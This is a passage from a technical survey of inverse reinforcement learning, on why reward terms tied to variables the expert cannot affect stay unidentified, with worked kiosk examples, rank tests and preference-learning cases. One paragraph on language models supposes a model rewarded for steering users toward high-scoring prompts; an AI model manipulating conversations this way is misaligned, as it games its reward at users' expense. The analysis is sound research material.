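*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error when a recovered reward is used in an environment where the experts didn't act. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals, and more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. The bound on this second error multiplies how strongly the new environment's policy depends on these directions by the square of the largest reward parameters the observer allows.

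They do not discuss exogenous variables, but the result also applies to such variables. The term g belongs to the unrevealed directions in every environment where e is exogenous. It adds nothing to the second error in those environments, because the policy doesn't depend on g. Once an agent can influence e, the policy does depend on g, and even a million more records of the old keepers would not reduce the resulting error.

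Their experiments show how large such an error can be in environments without special structure. They generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations from one environment, the recovered reward led to a loss of 0.18 in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. When the 100 demonstrations were spread over ten environments that differed evenly from one another, the loss was about 0.03. For ordinary directions of the reward, varying the environments can therefore reduce errors that more demonstrations from the same environment can't. For g, variety doesn't help either, unless the expert can affect e in at least one environment.

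### Slower training

A recovered reward with the right optimal policy can still be bad to train on, because an exogenous term adds noise to learning. Dietterich and colleagues measured this effect in their mobile phone example, using a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent chose the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band.

The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q from experience. One agent learned from the full reward. For two others, a program first estimated which part of the state was exogenous, predicted the reward from that part and subtracted the prediction from the full reward. These two agents reached their final performance in 165 steps. By then, the agent with the full reward had made 73 per cent of the same improvement, and it needed about 90 more steps to make the rest.

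Dietterich and colleagues also tested the exception mentioned earlier, in which the exogenous and endogenous rewards partly offset each other. As their theory predicted, an agent that received only the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward. The two agents with automatically cleaned rewards kept up with the full-reward agent, because the program had found further exogenous variation that the designers hadn't noticed.

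Both effects can occur at the kiosk. A keeper who always stands in the square earns 4 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. With the bonus of 10, the keeper earns 10 on wet days, so the gap between dry and wet days grows from 4 to 6. The variance of the total reward is then 2.25 times as large, and estimating its average to the same accuracy takes 2.25 times as many trials. With a bonus of 4, the keeper would earn 4 every day in the square, and one trial would be enough. The same bonus would add variation in the arcade, where the reward did not vary before. Behaviour does not determine g, so an observer who is sure that e will stay exogenous could choose g to make training easier without changing the best policy.

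### Learning what people want

Suppose the experts are people in general, and a machine infers its objective from their behaviour. Rolland and colleagues do not make the following argument, which is an inference from the theorem. People's behaviour gives no evidence about the intrinsic value of things they could not affect. This does no harm as long as the machine can't affect those things either. But a machine more capable than the people it learned from may be able to affect them, and its policy would then depend on a part of the reward for which it has no evidence.

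The missing part of the reward can be as ordinary as income. A long record of what farmers planted before their region had irrigation may show how much better one crop does than another in a dry year. But if the model treats rainfall as exogenous, the record can't show how much a wet year is worth to a farmer whatever the crop, though this may be a large part of the farmer's income. A system that learned its reward from the record could give sound advice on planting, but it would lack the value of a wet year, which it would need to manage the region's water.

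The machine could predict the farmers perfectly in any number of climates, whatever value it assigned to a wet year, so good performance before the change would not show whether that value was right. The value would come from its designers' assumptions or the details of the fitting procedure, and it could be too high or too low.

How much this matters depends on how often people have no influence over a variable. Few things in human life are strictly exogenous. People who dislike rain can move to a drier place, and their moves are evidence about the weather they prefer. The theorem doesn't apply when such choices are common and the observer's model includes them. When they are rare or difficult, the observer is closer to the case of a very small β, where the data could in principle identify the right reward but one with the wrong sign fits almost as well. The concern is strongest for conditions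 that everyone in the record had to accept but a later system could change.

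## What assumptions or further data would settle the undetermined part?

People can't affect the weather, so their choices don't show how much they value a wet day. An observer who needs to know can either assume something about the reward that rules out most of the candidates or collect a kind of data that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Rewards built from known features

Rolland and colleagues consider an observer who knows that the reward is a weighted sum of d given features:

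r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a)

A feature is any function of the state and action, such as a firm's sales, and no feature may be a combination of the others. The observer only has to find the d weights. If two sets of weights both explain the experts, their rewards differ by a combination of the features, and this combination must also lie in the undetermined part of the reward. The weights are therefore unique if the only such combination is zero. (If some combination of the features equals a constant, the observer finds the reward only up to that constant.)

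The rank test extends to this case if we add d columns for the weights to the matrix for two experts, along with rows that restrict any change in the reward to a combination of the features. If the rank is 2|S| + d, the observer can find the weights exactly.

Rolland and colleagues tried this on their model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies exogenously. The three features were the firm's output, the capital left after wear, and the investment. Output is productivity times next period's capital raised to the power 0.55. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1, since output and remaining capital are valuable and investment costs money. Without the features, data from two firms left 248 directions of the reward undetermined. With them, the rank was 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and the recovered reward matched the true one exactly.

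The exogenous terms drop out because no combination of the three features depends on productivity alone. If productivity and capital are fixed while investment varies, output follows a curve and the cost of investment follows a straight line, so no weighted sum of the two stays constant unless both weights are zero. The remaining feature, old capital, varies with capital, so its weight must also be zero.

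Now suppose the observer adds productivity as a fourth feature. Productivity depends only on the exogenous variable, so it lies in the undetermined part for every firm. The matrix gains a column, but its rank stays at 803, while exact identification would now require 804. The weight on productivity could be any number: it would be negative if the government paid firms a subsidy in bad years, and positive if the owner enjoyed a boom.

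The result therefore depends on the assumption that productivity can be left out of the model, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The firms' behaviour can be inconsistent with the three-feature model in many other ways, because three weights have to explain the choice probabilities in 400 states for each of two firms. But their behaviour can't be used to test whether productivity was wrongly left out, because the model fits equally well with any weight on productivity.

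The three features may also be less restrictive than the rank suggests. In the original model, before Rolland and colleagues put capital on a grid, next period's capital k' is exactly the sum of the second and third features, so the shaping term k − γk' is a combination of those two features. If wear is 10 per cent and γ is 0.9, for example, the weights 1, 1.21 and −1.9 lead to the same investment as 1, 1 and −1. This requires both firms to have the same discount factor, as they seem to in the experiment. The reported rank shows that something in the computed model breaks the equality between k' and the sum of the two features, most likely the rounding of capital to 20 levels. If so, the second and third weights are identified only because of the grid. Adding a firm with a different discount factor would identify them properly, but it would not help identify the weight on productivity.

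### An action whose reward is known

Econometricians usually assume that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, under this assumption, the behaviour of a single expert is enough to determine the whole reward. Kang's example is a classic study of when a bus garage replaces its engines, in which replacement is the anchor action and the cost of a new engine is part of the model.

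The proof is short. Two rewards that fit one expert differ by u(s) − γ E[u(s')|s,a] for some function u. If both have the known value for the anchor action a_s, the difference is zero there, so

u(s) = γ E[u(s')|s,a_s] for every state s.

Let M be the largest absolute value that u takes. The right side can't exceed γM in size, so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below one, M must be zero, and the two rewards are the same.

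Kang's version of the proof also gives a way to calculate the reward. With λ = 1 and an anchor reward of zero, the value function satisfies

V(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + γ E[V(s')|s,a_s].

V is the value of taking the anchor action forever and receiving −log π(a_s|s) each time. The less often the expert takes the anchor action in a state, the more value the expert must lose by taking it there. Once the observer knows V, they can compute the reward from Cao and colleagues' formula.

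Rawat and Rust describe a newer condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026). The observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, but doesn't have to know the reward of any single action. The same argument works if we average over that policy's actions instead of fixing one action. The anchor action is the special case where the policy always picks a_s.

#### When the anchor is wrong

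Suppose an observer of the kiosk in town 1 takes choosing the arcade as the anchor and sets its reward to zero in every state, although the true values in the four states are 4, 2, 0 and 2. The recovered reward for choosing the square is 0.8 after a dry day and 0 after a wet one, which are the log-odds of the keeper's choices. This reward fits town 1 perfectly but fails in other climates.

An observer who also has records from town 2 would notice the mistake. The same anchor gives 0.4 and −0.4 there, so the two keepers no longer seem to share a reward. Comparing several experts can therefore expose a false anchor, unless the assumed rewards are wrong by an amount that depends only on the weather. If they are 10 too high on every wet day, for example, both towns give the same recovered reward with the extra 10 included, and records from more towns would not reveal the error.

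This helps settle a disagreement between the two surveys. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about a single environment, where every policy is optimal for exactly one reward that satisfies the anchor condition. But the assumption restricts the reward once someone uses that reward in a second environment or to compare people's welfare, which are the uses Rawat and Rust have in mind.

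Once enough experts have revealed everything except the exogenous part, g(e), the observer can determine it from one known reward for each value of e, without needing an anchor in every state. For the kiosk, it's enough to know that a day in the arcade is worth 2 in either weather. For the firm, 20 known rewards are enough, rather than 400.

### Preferring simple rewards

When nobody can supply such values, an observer might choose the simplest reward that fits the expert's behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* tests two versions of this idea on tasks with a deadline and rewards that may change over time.

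The first algorithm looks for the reward that changes as few times as possible. It starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending the current interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the expert's choices, then starting a new interval. This provably gives the smallest number of changes. In tests on a grid of 25 squares with five true changes, it found all five when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but only about one when given 200,000 runs.

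Choosing the reward with the fewest changes does not identify g. Adding any fixed g(e) to a reward that fits gives another that fits and changes at the same times. The algorithm can return any of these rewards, so which g the observer gets depends on the equation solver. If the true g changed, for example because the keeper grew tired of rain during the season, the algorithm would not count the change, since a constant g explains the same choices.

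The second version assumes that a few unknown features generate all the rewards over time, so a matrix with each period's reward as a column has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and so also measures the size of the rewards. This does select a g, because among rewards that differ only by exogenous terms, the nuclear norm is provably smallest when the rewards average zero over all the states and actions that share a value of e.

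For the kiosk, this would make a dry day worth 1 in the square and −1 in the arcade, and a wet day worth −1 in the square and 1 in the arcade. The keeper would seem to like dry and wet days equally on average, though a dry day is really worth 2 more. The method yields a small g, but there is no reason the true g should be small.

Rewards recovered in this way transferred well in the paper's tests. After learning on an open grid, an agent behaved almost as it would have under the true reward when the researchers added barriers or squares that were hard to leave. But these tests didn't involve an exogenous variable, because the state was only the agent's position, which the agent controlled.

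Bayesian methods make the same kind of choice more explicitly. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and update it with the observed behaviour. Since g doesn't change the probability of any choice, the data can't change what the observer believes about g, given the rest of the reward. The observer can therefore learn about g only if the prior links it to something that behaviour reveals. For instance, the observer might believe that people who strongly prefer cover in the rain also tend to dislike rain.

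### Experts who can move away

Behaviour reveals more about the reward when the expert can influence the exogenous variable, as with the working weather dial, or can choose which climate to face. Suppose a keeper chooses between the towns once, on a dry day, and receives a bonus b for each wet day. From the values calculated earlier, the log-odds of choosing town 2 are 0.25b − 0.61. A keeper with no bonus chooses town 2 with probability 0.35, and one with a bonus of 10 chooses it with probability 0.87. If many keepers with the same reward make this choice, the observer can estimate b from the proportion who choose town 2.

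This works because the weather at the keeper's location now depends on what the keeper does. But the towns may also differ in rent, customers or neighbours. If living in town 2 has an unknown extra value c, the log-odds become 0.25b + c − 0.61, and the observer learns only the sum 0.25b + c. Economists who estimate the value of a good climate from where people live must likewise separate that value from the effects of everything else that varies between places.

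Keepers who like rain will also tend to move to the wetter town, so keepers in different towns no longer share a reward. As long as they differ only in g, this doesn't harm what the observer learns from their pitches, because g doesn't affect those choices.

### Leaving for something of known value

Rawat and Rust describe an application where leaving altogether identifies the reward. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, and used the estimated rewards to compare pricing policies. They found that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would raise revenue.

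If the expert can leave and the value of leaving is known to be zero, the Q of one action is known, and the choice probabilities then give all the others. The value of the state is then

V(s) = −λ log π(leave|s).

If an expert rarely leaves the task from a given state, that state must be valuable. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the reward for every action that keeps the expert in the task, including any part of the reward that depends only on e.

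The theorem still holds, because an expert who leaves stops receiving this part of the reward. If the keeper gets a wet-day bonus only while running the kiosk, the bonus depends on both the weather and whether the keeper is still in business, so it is not a function of the exogenous variable alone.

For example, suppose that someone offers to buy the kiosk in town 1, at the start of a day when it stands in the arcade. The offer is worth 6 to the keeper in the same units as the rewards, and leaving brings nothing else. The probability that the keeper refuses is:

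| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for rain | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Bonus of 2 on each wet day, only while in business | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Bonus of 2 on each wet day, whether or not the keeper sells | 0.57 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the keeper can enjoy the rain just as much after selling the kiosk, so the bonus doesn't affect the decision. If the value of leaving depends on e in an unknown way, the observer learns only how much better or worse off the keeper is in business than out of it in each kind of weather. If the value of leaving is unknown but the same in all weather, the observer can learn the reward except for an added constant.

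The assumption may be doubtful for readers of fiction too. A reader who drops a series does something else with the time, which may be worth more at weekends or in the holidays. In the model, a better alternative at weekends would then appear as a weaker liking for the series on those days.

### Comparing histories

Instead of waiting for a revealing choice, the observer can ask the expert to compare two histories, meaning two records of states and actions. A common model of the answers is that the log-odds of preferring one history equal the difference between their total discounted rewards. The exogenous terms contribute

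Σ γ^t ( g(e_t) − g(e'_t) ),

where e_t and e'_t are the values of the exogenous variable at step t in the two histories. If the weather was the same in both, this sum is zero, and the answer contains nothing about g. An observer could ask a keeper a thousand questions about which pitch would have been better last week and still not learn whether the keeper likes rain. One question about a dry day in the arcade and a wet day in the arcade, put to enough keepers, would reveal it, because the log-odds of preferring the wet day are exactly b.

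Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare sources of data by which changes to the reward each one can't reveal. They let the reward depend on the next state as well. Besides potential shaping, an expert's policy then can't reveal any change that redistributes reward among the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. Comparisons between histories can reveal such a change because they concern the next states that actually occurred.

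An exogenous reward term can be split into these two kinds of change:

g(e) = [ u(e) − γu(e') ] + γ [ u(e') − E[u(e')|e] ]

As before, u is the potential for g. The first bracket is potential shaping, and over a long history it cancels to u(e₀), which depends only on the first day's weather. The second bracket is the effect of chance in the weather. In town 1 with a bonus of 10, it adds 5.63 when a wet day follows a dry one and subtracts 0.63 when another dry day follows. These effects average zero, so a keeper who has to choose in advance ignores them, but they make the history with rain worth more than the history without it.

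If experts have already revealed everything except g, the observer needs only enough kinds of comparison to link all the values of e. That means one kind for the kiosk, three for the grid's four winds, and 104 for the small shop, whose state has 105 combinations of weekday, weather and price. If the keeper almost always gives the same answer, as with a bonus of 10, the observer learns little except that b is large. The observer could then add a payment to the dry day and raise it until the keeper gives each answer equally often. At that point the payment equals b, provided it is in the same units as the reward.

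All this assumes that people compare histories by how good each one was as a whole. They might instead judge how well the person acted, given what was known at the time. A natural measure of this is Q(s,a) − V(s), the value of an action relative to the value of its state. But this equals λ log π(a|s), which is the same for every reward that fits the expert, so such answers give no information about g, even when the weather differs between the two histories. The question therefore has to make clear that it is about the outcome.

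### Answers to the same prompt

Developers of language models often ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt x, so the exogenous variable x is the same for both answers. The developers then train a reward model r to score answers so that the log-odds of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ match r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Adding any function f(x) to the scores leaves every difference unchanged, so f(x) is undetermined in the same way as g(e).

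In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) make use of this freedom. They consider a model that maximises the reward but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. Its reward can then be written as

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. This is the one-step counterpart of the formula of Cao and colleagues, with β log Z(x) in the place of the value function. The last term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the model on the comparisons directly, without first training a separate reward model.

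The missing term f(x) makes no difference when choosing an answer to a given prompt. It matters if someone uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts, for example to find the prompts on which the model does worst. A low score may then reflect f(x) rather than a poor answer.

The undetermined term f(x) could also matter in a long conversation, though this is an inference from the theorem and not a result of Rafailov and colleagues. What the user writes next depends partly on the model's answer, so later prompts are not exogenous. A model trained to maximise the sum of the scores over a conversation would be rewarded for steering the user towards prompts with a high f(x), even though no comparison had measured f. Comparisons between whole conversations would help determine f, because two conversations that start with the same prompt can contain different prompts later.

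### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can collect only limited data can also choose which experts to watch or which questions to ask. Whether this helps determine g depends on the available choices. In Amin and Singh's most permissive setting, the observer could determine g by giving the expert control over the weather. Adding walls to a maze can show more about the value of different squares, but not about the value of a wind the agent can't affect.

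The same limit applies to Villin and colleagues' work on selecting environments for new demonstrations. If the expert can't affect e in any available environment, a procedure that runs until it has determined the whole reward will never stop. It would be better to stop once the remaining candidate rewards differ only by functions of e, and then ask a different kind of question.

Observing experts with different planning horizons helps only with the other ambiguities. Rawat and Rust cite a result of Yao and colleagues (2024) that such experts' behaviour can reveal both their rewards and discount factors, so we would not need to know the discount factors in advance.

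In machine teaching, the teacher chooses the data and already knows the true reward, so they can more easily find a revealing question. In the 2026 study of teaching across several environments, the teacher can combine different kinds of feedback. To convey the value of rain, a teacher can compare a dry day with a wet one, but further demonstrations of where to put the kiosk would not help.

### Acting without knowing g

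If none of this is possible, one can still choose an action that does reasonably well under every reward that fits the data. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose a reward according to how it will be used. The best reward for that use may not fit the data itself, for example because it is a compromise between several that do.

The effect of being cautious about an exogenous variable depends on whether the new agent can influence it. If it can't, all the values of g lead to the same policy, so the agent loses nothing by being cautious. This is a reason to prevent an agent from influencing such variables where possible.

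Suppose, however, that the agent has the working weather dial, and the observer believes that the bonus b for a wet day lies between −10 and 10. If we ignore the entropy bonus, the agent gets 4 on a dry day in the square and 2 + b on a wet day in the arcade, and must choose what share of days to make wet. Its regret is the difference between the best possible daily reward and the reward it gets. The regret could be as high as 8 if every day is dry and 12 if every day is wet. Making 40 per cent of days wet minimises the largest possible regret, which is then 4.8.

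A different cautious rule would maximise the worst possible reward. The agent would then make every day dry, which guarantees 4. But this result depends on placing the uncertainty on wet days. The observer could instead treat the wet-day rewards as fixed and let the dry-day rewards vary by up to 10 in either direction. A dry day could then be worth as little as −6, while a wet day in the arcade would always be worth 2, so the same rule would make every day wet. The two descriptions differ only by an added constant, which behaviour cannot reveal. Regret depends only on differences between rewards, so minimising the largest possible regret makes 40 per cent of days wet under either description.

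The result still depends on the assumed range for b, which we can't infer from the keepers' choices of pitch. We could infer it from comparisons between dry and wet days, even if there were too few to determine b precisely. If they showed that b lies between −3 and 3, the best share of wet days would fall to 17 per cent and the largest possible regret would fall from 4.8 to 0.83.

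## How can one detect the problem when the dynamics are only estimated?

The rank tests described so far assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. In practice the observer estimates them from records, and an exogenous variable then no longer shows up as an exact loss of rank. A workable check has five steps:

1. List the variables that the experts' actions might not affect, including combinations of variables.
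2. For each one, test whether its next value depends on the action or the rest of the state, once its current value is known.
3. Estimate the transition tables and build the stacked matrix for the observed experts.
4. Compare the matrix's smallest singular values with the likely estimation error.
5. Turn the vectors that belong to those small values into changes to the reward, and see whether these changes depend only on the listed variables.

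### Testing one variable

Suppose an observer in town 1 has records of 100 dry days. Rain followed on 7 of the 69 days when the keeper chose the square and 3 of the 31 days when the keeper chose the arcade. Both frequencies are about 10%, which suggests that the choice does not affect the weather.

*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a Bayesian test to compare two hypotheses. The first is that each state has one set of transition probabilities, whatever the action, and the second is that each state has a separate set for each action. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the records' probabilities under the two hypotheses. For the 100 dry days, if all chances of rain are equally likely beforehand, the records are about six times as probable without an influence as with one.

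Zhang and colleagues had in mind a phone app that decides when to send people messages encouraging them to walk. The messages can't change the weather, so the designers can leave weather out of the test. They only need to test whether messages change how people engage with the app later.

This test checks only the action, but an action could also affect x today, and x could affect e tomorrow. The observer should therefore also compare days when the kiosk stood in the square with days when it stood in the arcade.

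The test can also suggest that an expert influences a variable that the expert only predicts. If the keeper listens to a forecast that the observer doesn't record, rain will follow the choice of the arcade more often than the choice of the square. The observer might conclude that choosing the arcade brings rain, and then treat the keeper's choices as evidence that the keeper likes rain. Adding the forecast to the state would solve this, as would a period in which the keeper picks pitches at random.

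### Why rank is fragile

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. For the stacked matrix, the number of zero singular values equals the number of free directions in the reward. For the two keepers in town 2 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the eight singular values are

0, 0, 0.10, 0.23, 1.27, 1.70, 2.02 and 2.14.

One zero belongs to the overall constant and the other to the weather.

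Now suppose the observer estimates the chance of rain separately for every state and choice. The eight estimated frequencies will almost always differ slightly because of sampling error. The second zero then becomes a small positive number, and the rank rises from 6 to 7, the rank required for identification up to a constant. More data would make this number smaller but almost never exactly zero.

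An observer who trusted this rank would calculate a definite value for a wet day. That value would reflect only chance variation in the records, and would be the same whether the keeper's true bonus for rain was 10 or −10.

The singular values are more informative than the rank. In this example, if the error in each action's estimated table is at most ε, each singular value moves by at most ε. (The error is measured in the spectral norm, the greatest length that the error matrix can give to a unit vector.) If ε is below about 0.05, the two values that should be zero stay clearly below the third, and the observer can see that two directions are missing.

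To interpret these directions, the observer takes the first expert's part v₁ of each vector and computes the reward change v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')|s,a]. If the weather is the cause, the result is one number for dry days and another for wet days, apart from estimation error. When several singular values are small, their vectors may mix different ambiguities, so the observer should compare the whole space they span with the functions of e.

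This can also reveal an exogenous variable that nobody listed. On the grid with joined edges, where each move changes the colour of the agent's square, the vectors would produce a reward change that depends only on colour.

### A certificate that works in one direction

Rolland and colleagues provide a safeguard against trusting a rank that is due to noise. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix for two experts. If

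σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

then the true matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, and the experts identify the reward up to a constant. (The theorem as printed refers to an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values, which is what an implementer should compute.)

The right side is the most that estimation error can change a singular value. If the estimated value is larger than this, the true value can't be zero. At the kiosk there are two actions and the larger discount factor is 0.5, so the right side is ε. Without weather, σ is 0.23, and the observer can certify identification once the error is well below that.

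With exogenous weather, the true singular value is zero, so the certificate can never pass if ε is a valid bound. But failing the test doesn't prove that a variable is exogenous. The records may be too short, the experts may be too similar, or an action may have a real but weak influence. More data helps tell these cases apart. As the records grow, the estimated singular value keeps shrinking if the true value is zero, but levels off if the true value is small and positive.

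Rolland and colleagues also give a bound on the error in the tables. With N recorded transitions for each action, N/|S| from every state, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

|S| √( log(|S||A|/δ) / (2N) ) + 2(|S|+1) log(|S||A|/δ) / (3N).

For large N the first term dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. At the kiosk, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent probability takes about 17,000 transitions for each choice, or 34,000 in all. For the model of a firm with 400 states and 20 rates of investment, even an error of at most 0.1 would take about 96 million transitions for each rate.

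These guarantees cover the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. However, the bound assumes equal numbers of observations from every state, while real experts rarely visit some states and rarely take some actions in them. An observer can get a rougher but more practical estimate of the error by resampling the records many times and measuring how much the singular values vary.

One can use the principal angles of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead of singular values. These angles appear directly in their bound on transfer, and the error in the sine of an estimated angle is at most proportional to the error in the tables.

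The observer must also estimate the experts' policies, and none of this covers errors in those estimates. A small singular value magnifies these errors too. Along the direction with singular value 0.10, an error in the log choice probabilities can become ten times as large in the estimated values.

### Finding exogenous parts automatically

An exogenous part of the state can be a combination of recorded variables rather than a single one. In one of Dietterich and colleagues' test problems, the state consisted of two recorded quantities, each a mixture of an exogenous and an endogenous one. Actions influenced both recorded quantities, but a weighted difference of the two was exogenous.

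Their method searches for such combinations in a record of states, actions and next states. It looks for weighted sums of the variables whose next values are independent of the action and the rest of the state, given their own current values. It then looks for the set of these sums that captures the most variation. Because independence is hard to test directly, they use partial correlation, which measures the linear relation that remains between two quantities after accounting for a third. They accept a set if its partial correlation is below 0.05.

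One version of the algorithm starts by treating the whole state as exogenous, then reduces the number of combinations of state variables one at a time until a set passes. A faster version adds one combination at a time. It first looks for combinations that don't respond to the action. Some of these may still respond to the endogenous part of the state, so it checks each candidate again against both the action and the endogenous part before accepting it. Dietterich and colleagues ran both versions on a system of 30 mixed variables, half of them exogenous, and both sped up learning substantially.

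Partial correlation is a weakness for IRL because it can miss an action's influence. If an action makes rain more likely after some days and less likely after others, the linear relation may be close to zero even though the influence is strong. A weak influence can also be missed. If choosing the square raised the chance of rain by 0.01, the correlation between that choice and the next day's rain after dry days would be only about 0.015. Missing the influence may not harm a learner who only wants less noise in the reward, but an observer who wants to know the value of rain would lose the only evidence of it in the choices.

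The method also needs records in which the actions vary enough. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore for this purpose. In IRL the observer usually can't explore and has to rely on the actions the experts took.

### What a wrong classification does

If the observer doesn't notice that a variable is exogenous, the recovered reward contains an arbitrary value for it, as with the wet day above. Treating a variable as exogenous when it isn't causes a different error.

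Suppose choosing the square raises the chance of rain by 0.1, and the keeper in town 1 gets the bonus of 10 on wet days. The keeper now has an extra reason to choose the square, and does so with probability 0.77 after a dry day and 0.60 after a wet one. An observer who believes the weather is exogenous will pool all the records to estimate the chance of rain. If this observer also assumes that the reward depends only on the pitch and the weather, they will infer from the choices that the square is better than the arcade by 3.1 on dry days and worse by 1.1 on wet ones. In fact, it is better by 2 on dry days and worse by 2 on wet ones. The observer has taken some of the keeper's liking for rain to be a liking for the square.

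The pooled weather probabilities are also wrong, because they now depend on the policy that produced the records, as Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez warn. A keeper who chose the square more often would produce a record with more rain.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that wrongly assumes actions affect future states learns more slowly, while one that wrongly assumes they don't may never find the best policy. They let the designer set a prior probability for each hypothesis. An observer in IRL could do the same, but should then report how much the inferred reward changes with that probability.

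### An influence too weak to use

As with the small β in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, even a tiny influence on the weather makes the value of rain identifiable in principle. Three keepers would then be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if their patience and the persistence of their weather differed suitably. But this can take a lot of data, as the kiosk example shows.

Suppose that choosing the square in town 1 raises the chance of rain by 0.01. Adding 10 to the reward for wet days then moves the log-odds of choosing the square after a dry day by about 0.5 × 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.06. The probability of choosing it rises from 0.685 to 0.698. (It would be 0.690 without any influence, but a keeper with no bonus slightly dislikes the extra rain.) Here is how much data it takes to detect the bonus, and the influence itself, at two standard errors:

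| Increase in the chance of rain | Choices needed to detect a bonus of 10 | Dry days needed to detect the influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5,000 | about 17,000 |
| 0.1 | about 60 | about 200 |

All the choices counted here follow dry days. The middle column is optimistic because it assumes that the observer knows the size of the influence and everything else about the reward. The observer can learn only the product of the influence and the bonus from the choices, so an observer who is unsure whether the influence is 0.01 or 0.02 can't tell a bonus of 10 from a bonus of 5. A bonus of 1 would take about a hundred times as many choices to detect as a bonus of 10.

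If five days out of six are dry, the keeper would also need more than fifty years of daily records to notice an influence of 0.01. A keeper who doesn't know about the influence won't respond to it, so the keeper's choices contain no evidence about the bonus even though the rank condition holds. The observer's matrix should therefore contain the transition probabilities the experts believe, which may differ from the true ones.

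### Two errors in the printed algorithm

Anyone who implements the identification test from Rolland and colleagues' pseudocode needs to correct two errors. The pseudocode first checks that the stacked matrix A has rank 2|S| − 1, and then computes the value functions as (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, where b contains the differences between the experts' log-probabilities. One error is that this inverse never exists, because A has 2|S| columns and its rank is always lower than that, owing to a constant that can't be identified from behaviour.

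The usual solution is a pseudo-inverse, which returns the shortest of the vectors that fit best. In an exact calculation, all these vectors give the same reward up to a constant. With estimated tables, the implementer should also treat singular values below the noise level as zero, because otherwise the pseudo-inverse divides by them and magnifies the noise. When a variable is exogenous, this cut-off selects one g and prevents absurdly large values, but it provides no evidence about the true g.

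The second error is in the formula for the reward. The pseudocode gives

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + γ E[v₁(s')|s,a] − v₁(s),

but the last two terms should have the opposite signs, as in the formula of Cao and colleagues. With the printed signs, the result is 2λ log π₁(a|s) minus the correct reward. For the kiosk without weather, the square would come out worth 2 less than the arcade instead of 2 more. There is a simple way to notice the mistake. The reward computed from the first expert should equal the one computed from the second, and with the printed signs the two differ whenever the experts' policies do.

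The pseudocode for testing transfer to a new environment also has both errors. The version for rewards built from known features is correct when the features identify the reward exactly, because its matrix then has full rank and the pseudocode computes the reward from the feature weights. The errors are probably only in the printed text, since the rewards that Rolland and colleagues recovered in their experiments match the true ones.

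### How far apart are two rewards?

Researchers often test an IRL method by measuring the distance between the recovered reward and the true one. When the two differ by an exogenous term g(e), the result depends on which distance measure they use.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping, then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate. It removes only shaping that depends on the next state that actually occurs, and it doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. The standard form of g(e) is

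γ ( g(e') − average of g ),

which looks like a reward for arriving in a certain kind of weather. EPIC therefore counts g as a real difference. For the kiosk's original reward and the one with 10 added on wet days, the EPIC distance is 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, if all combinations of state, action and next state have equal weight.

STARC measures, developed later by Joar Skalse and colleagues, use the transition probabilities of a particular environment. They also ignore differences that average out over the possible next states. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in that environment in the same order. A bonus for rain doesn't change that order, so the distance between the two kiosk rewards is zero in either town. The distance would be positive if the weather dial worked.

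Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a pair of distances that shows the same contrast. One ignores potential shaping in a given environment, and the other ignores only constants. For the two kiosk rewards, the first distance is 0 in both towns and the second is 14.1. They prove that the loss from using the wrong reward in an environment lies between two multiples of the square of the first distance, measured in that environment. (Unlike EPIC and STARC, these distances do change if one reward is multiplied by a positive number, which matters because doubling the reward changes an entropy-regularised expert's choices.)

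The choice of measure should depend on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward must match the demonstrator's true preferences if it is used to understand a person, but need not if it is used for imitation. STARC or the first of the two distances is suitable for predicting how well a policy will do in a known environment, if it is computed with the transition probabilities of the environment where the policy will run. Using those of the experts' environment would hide the errors that appear when an agent gains influence over e.

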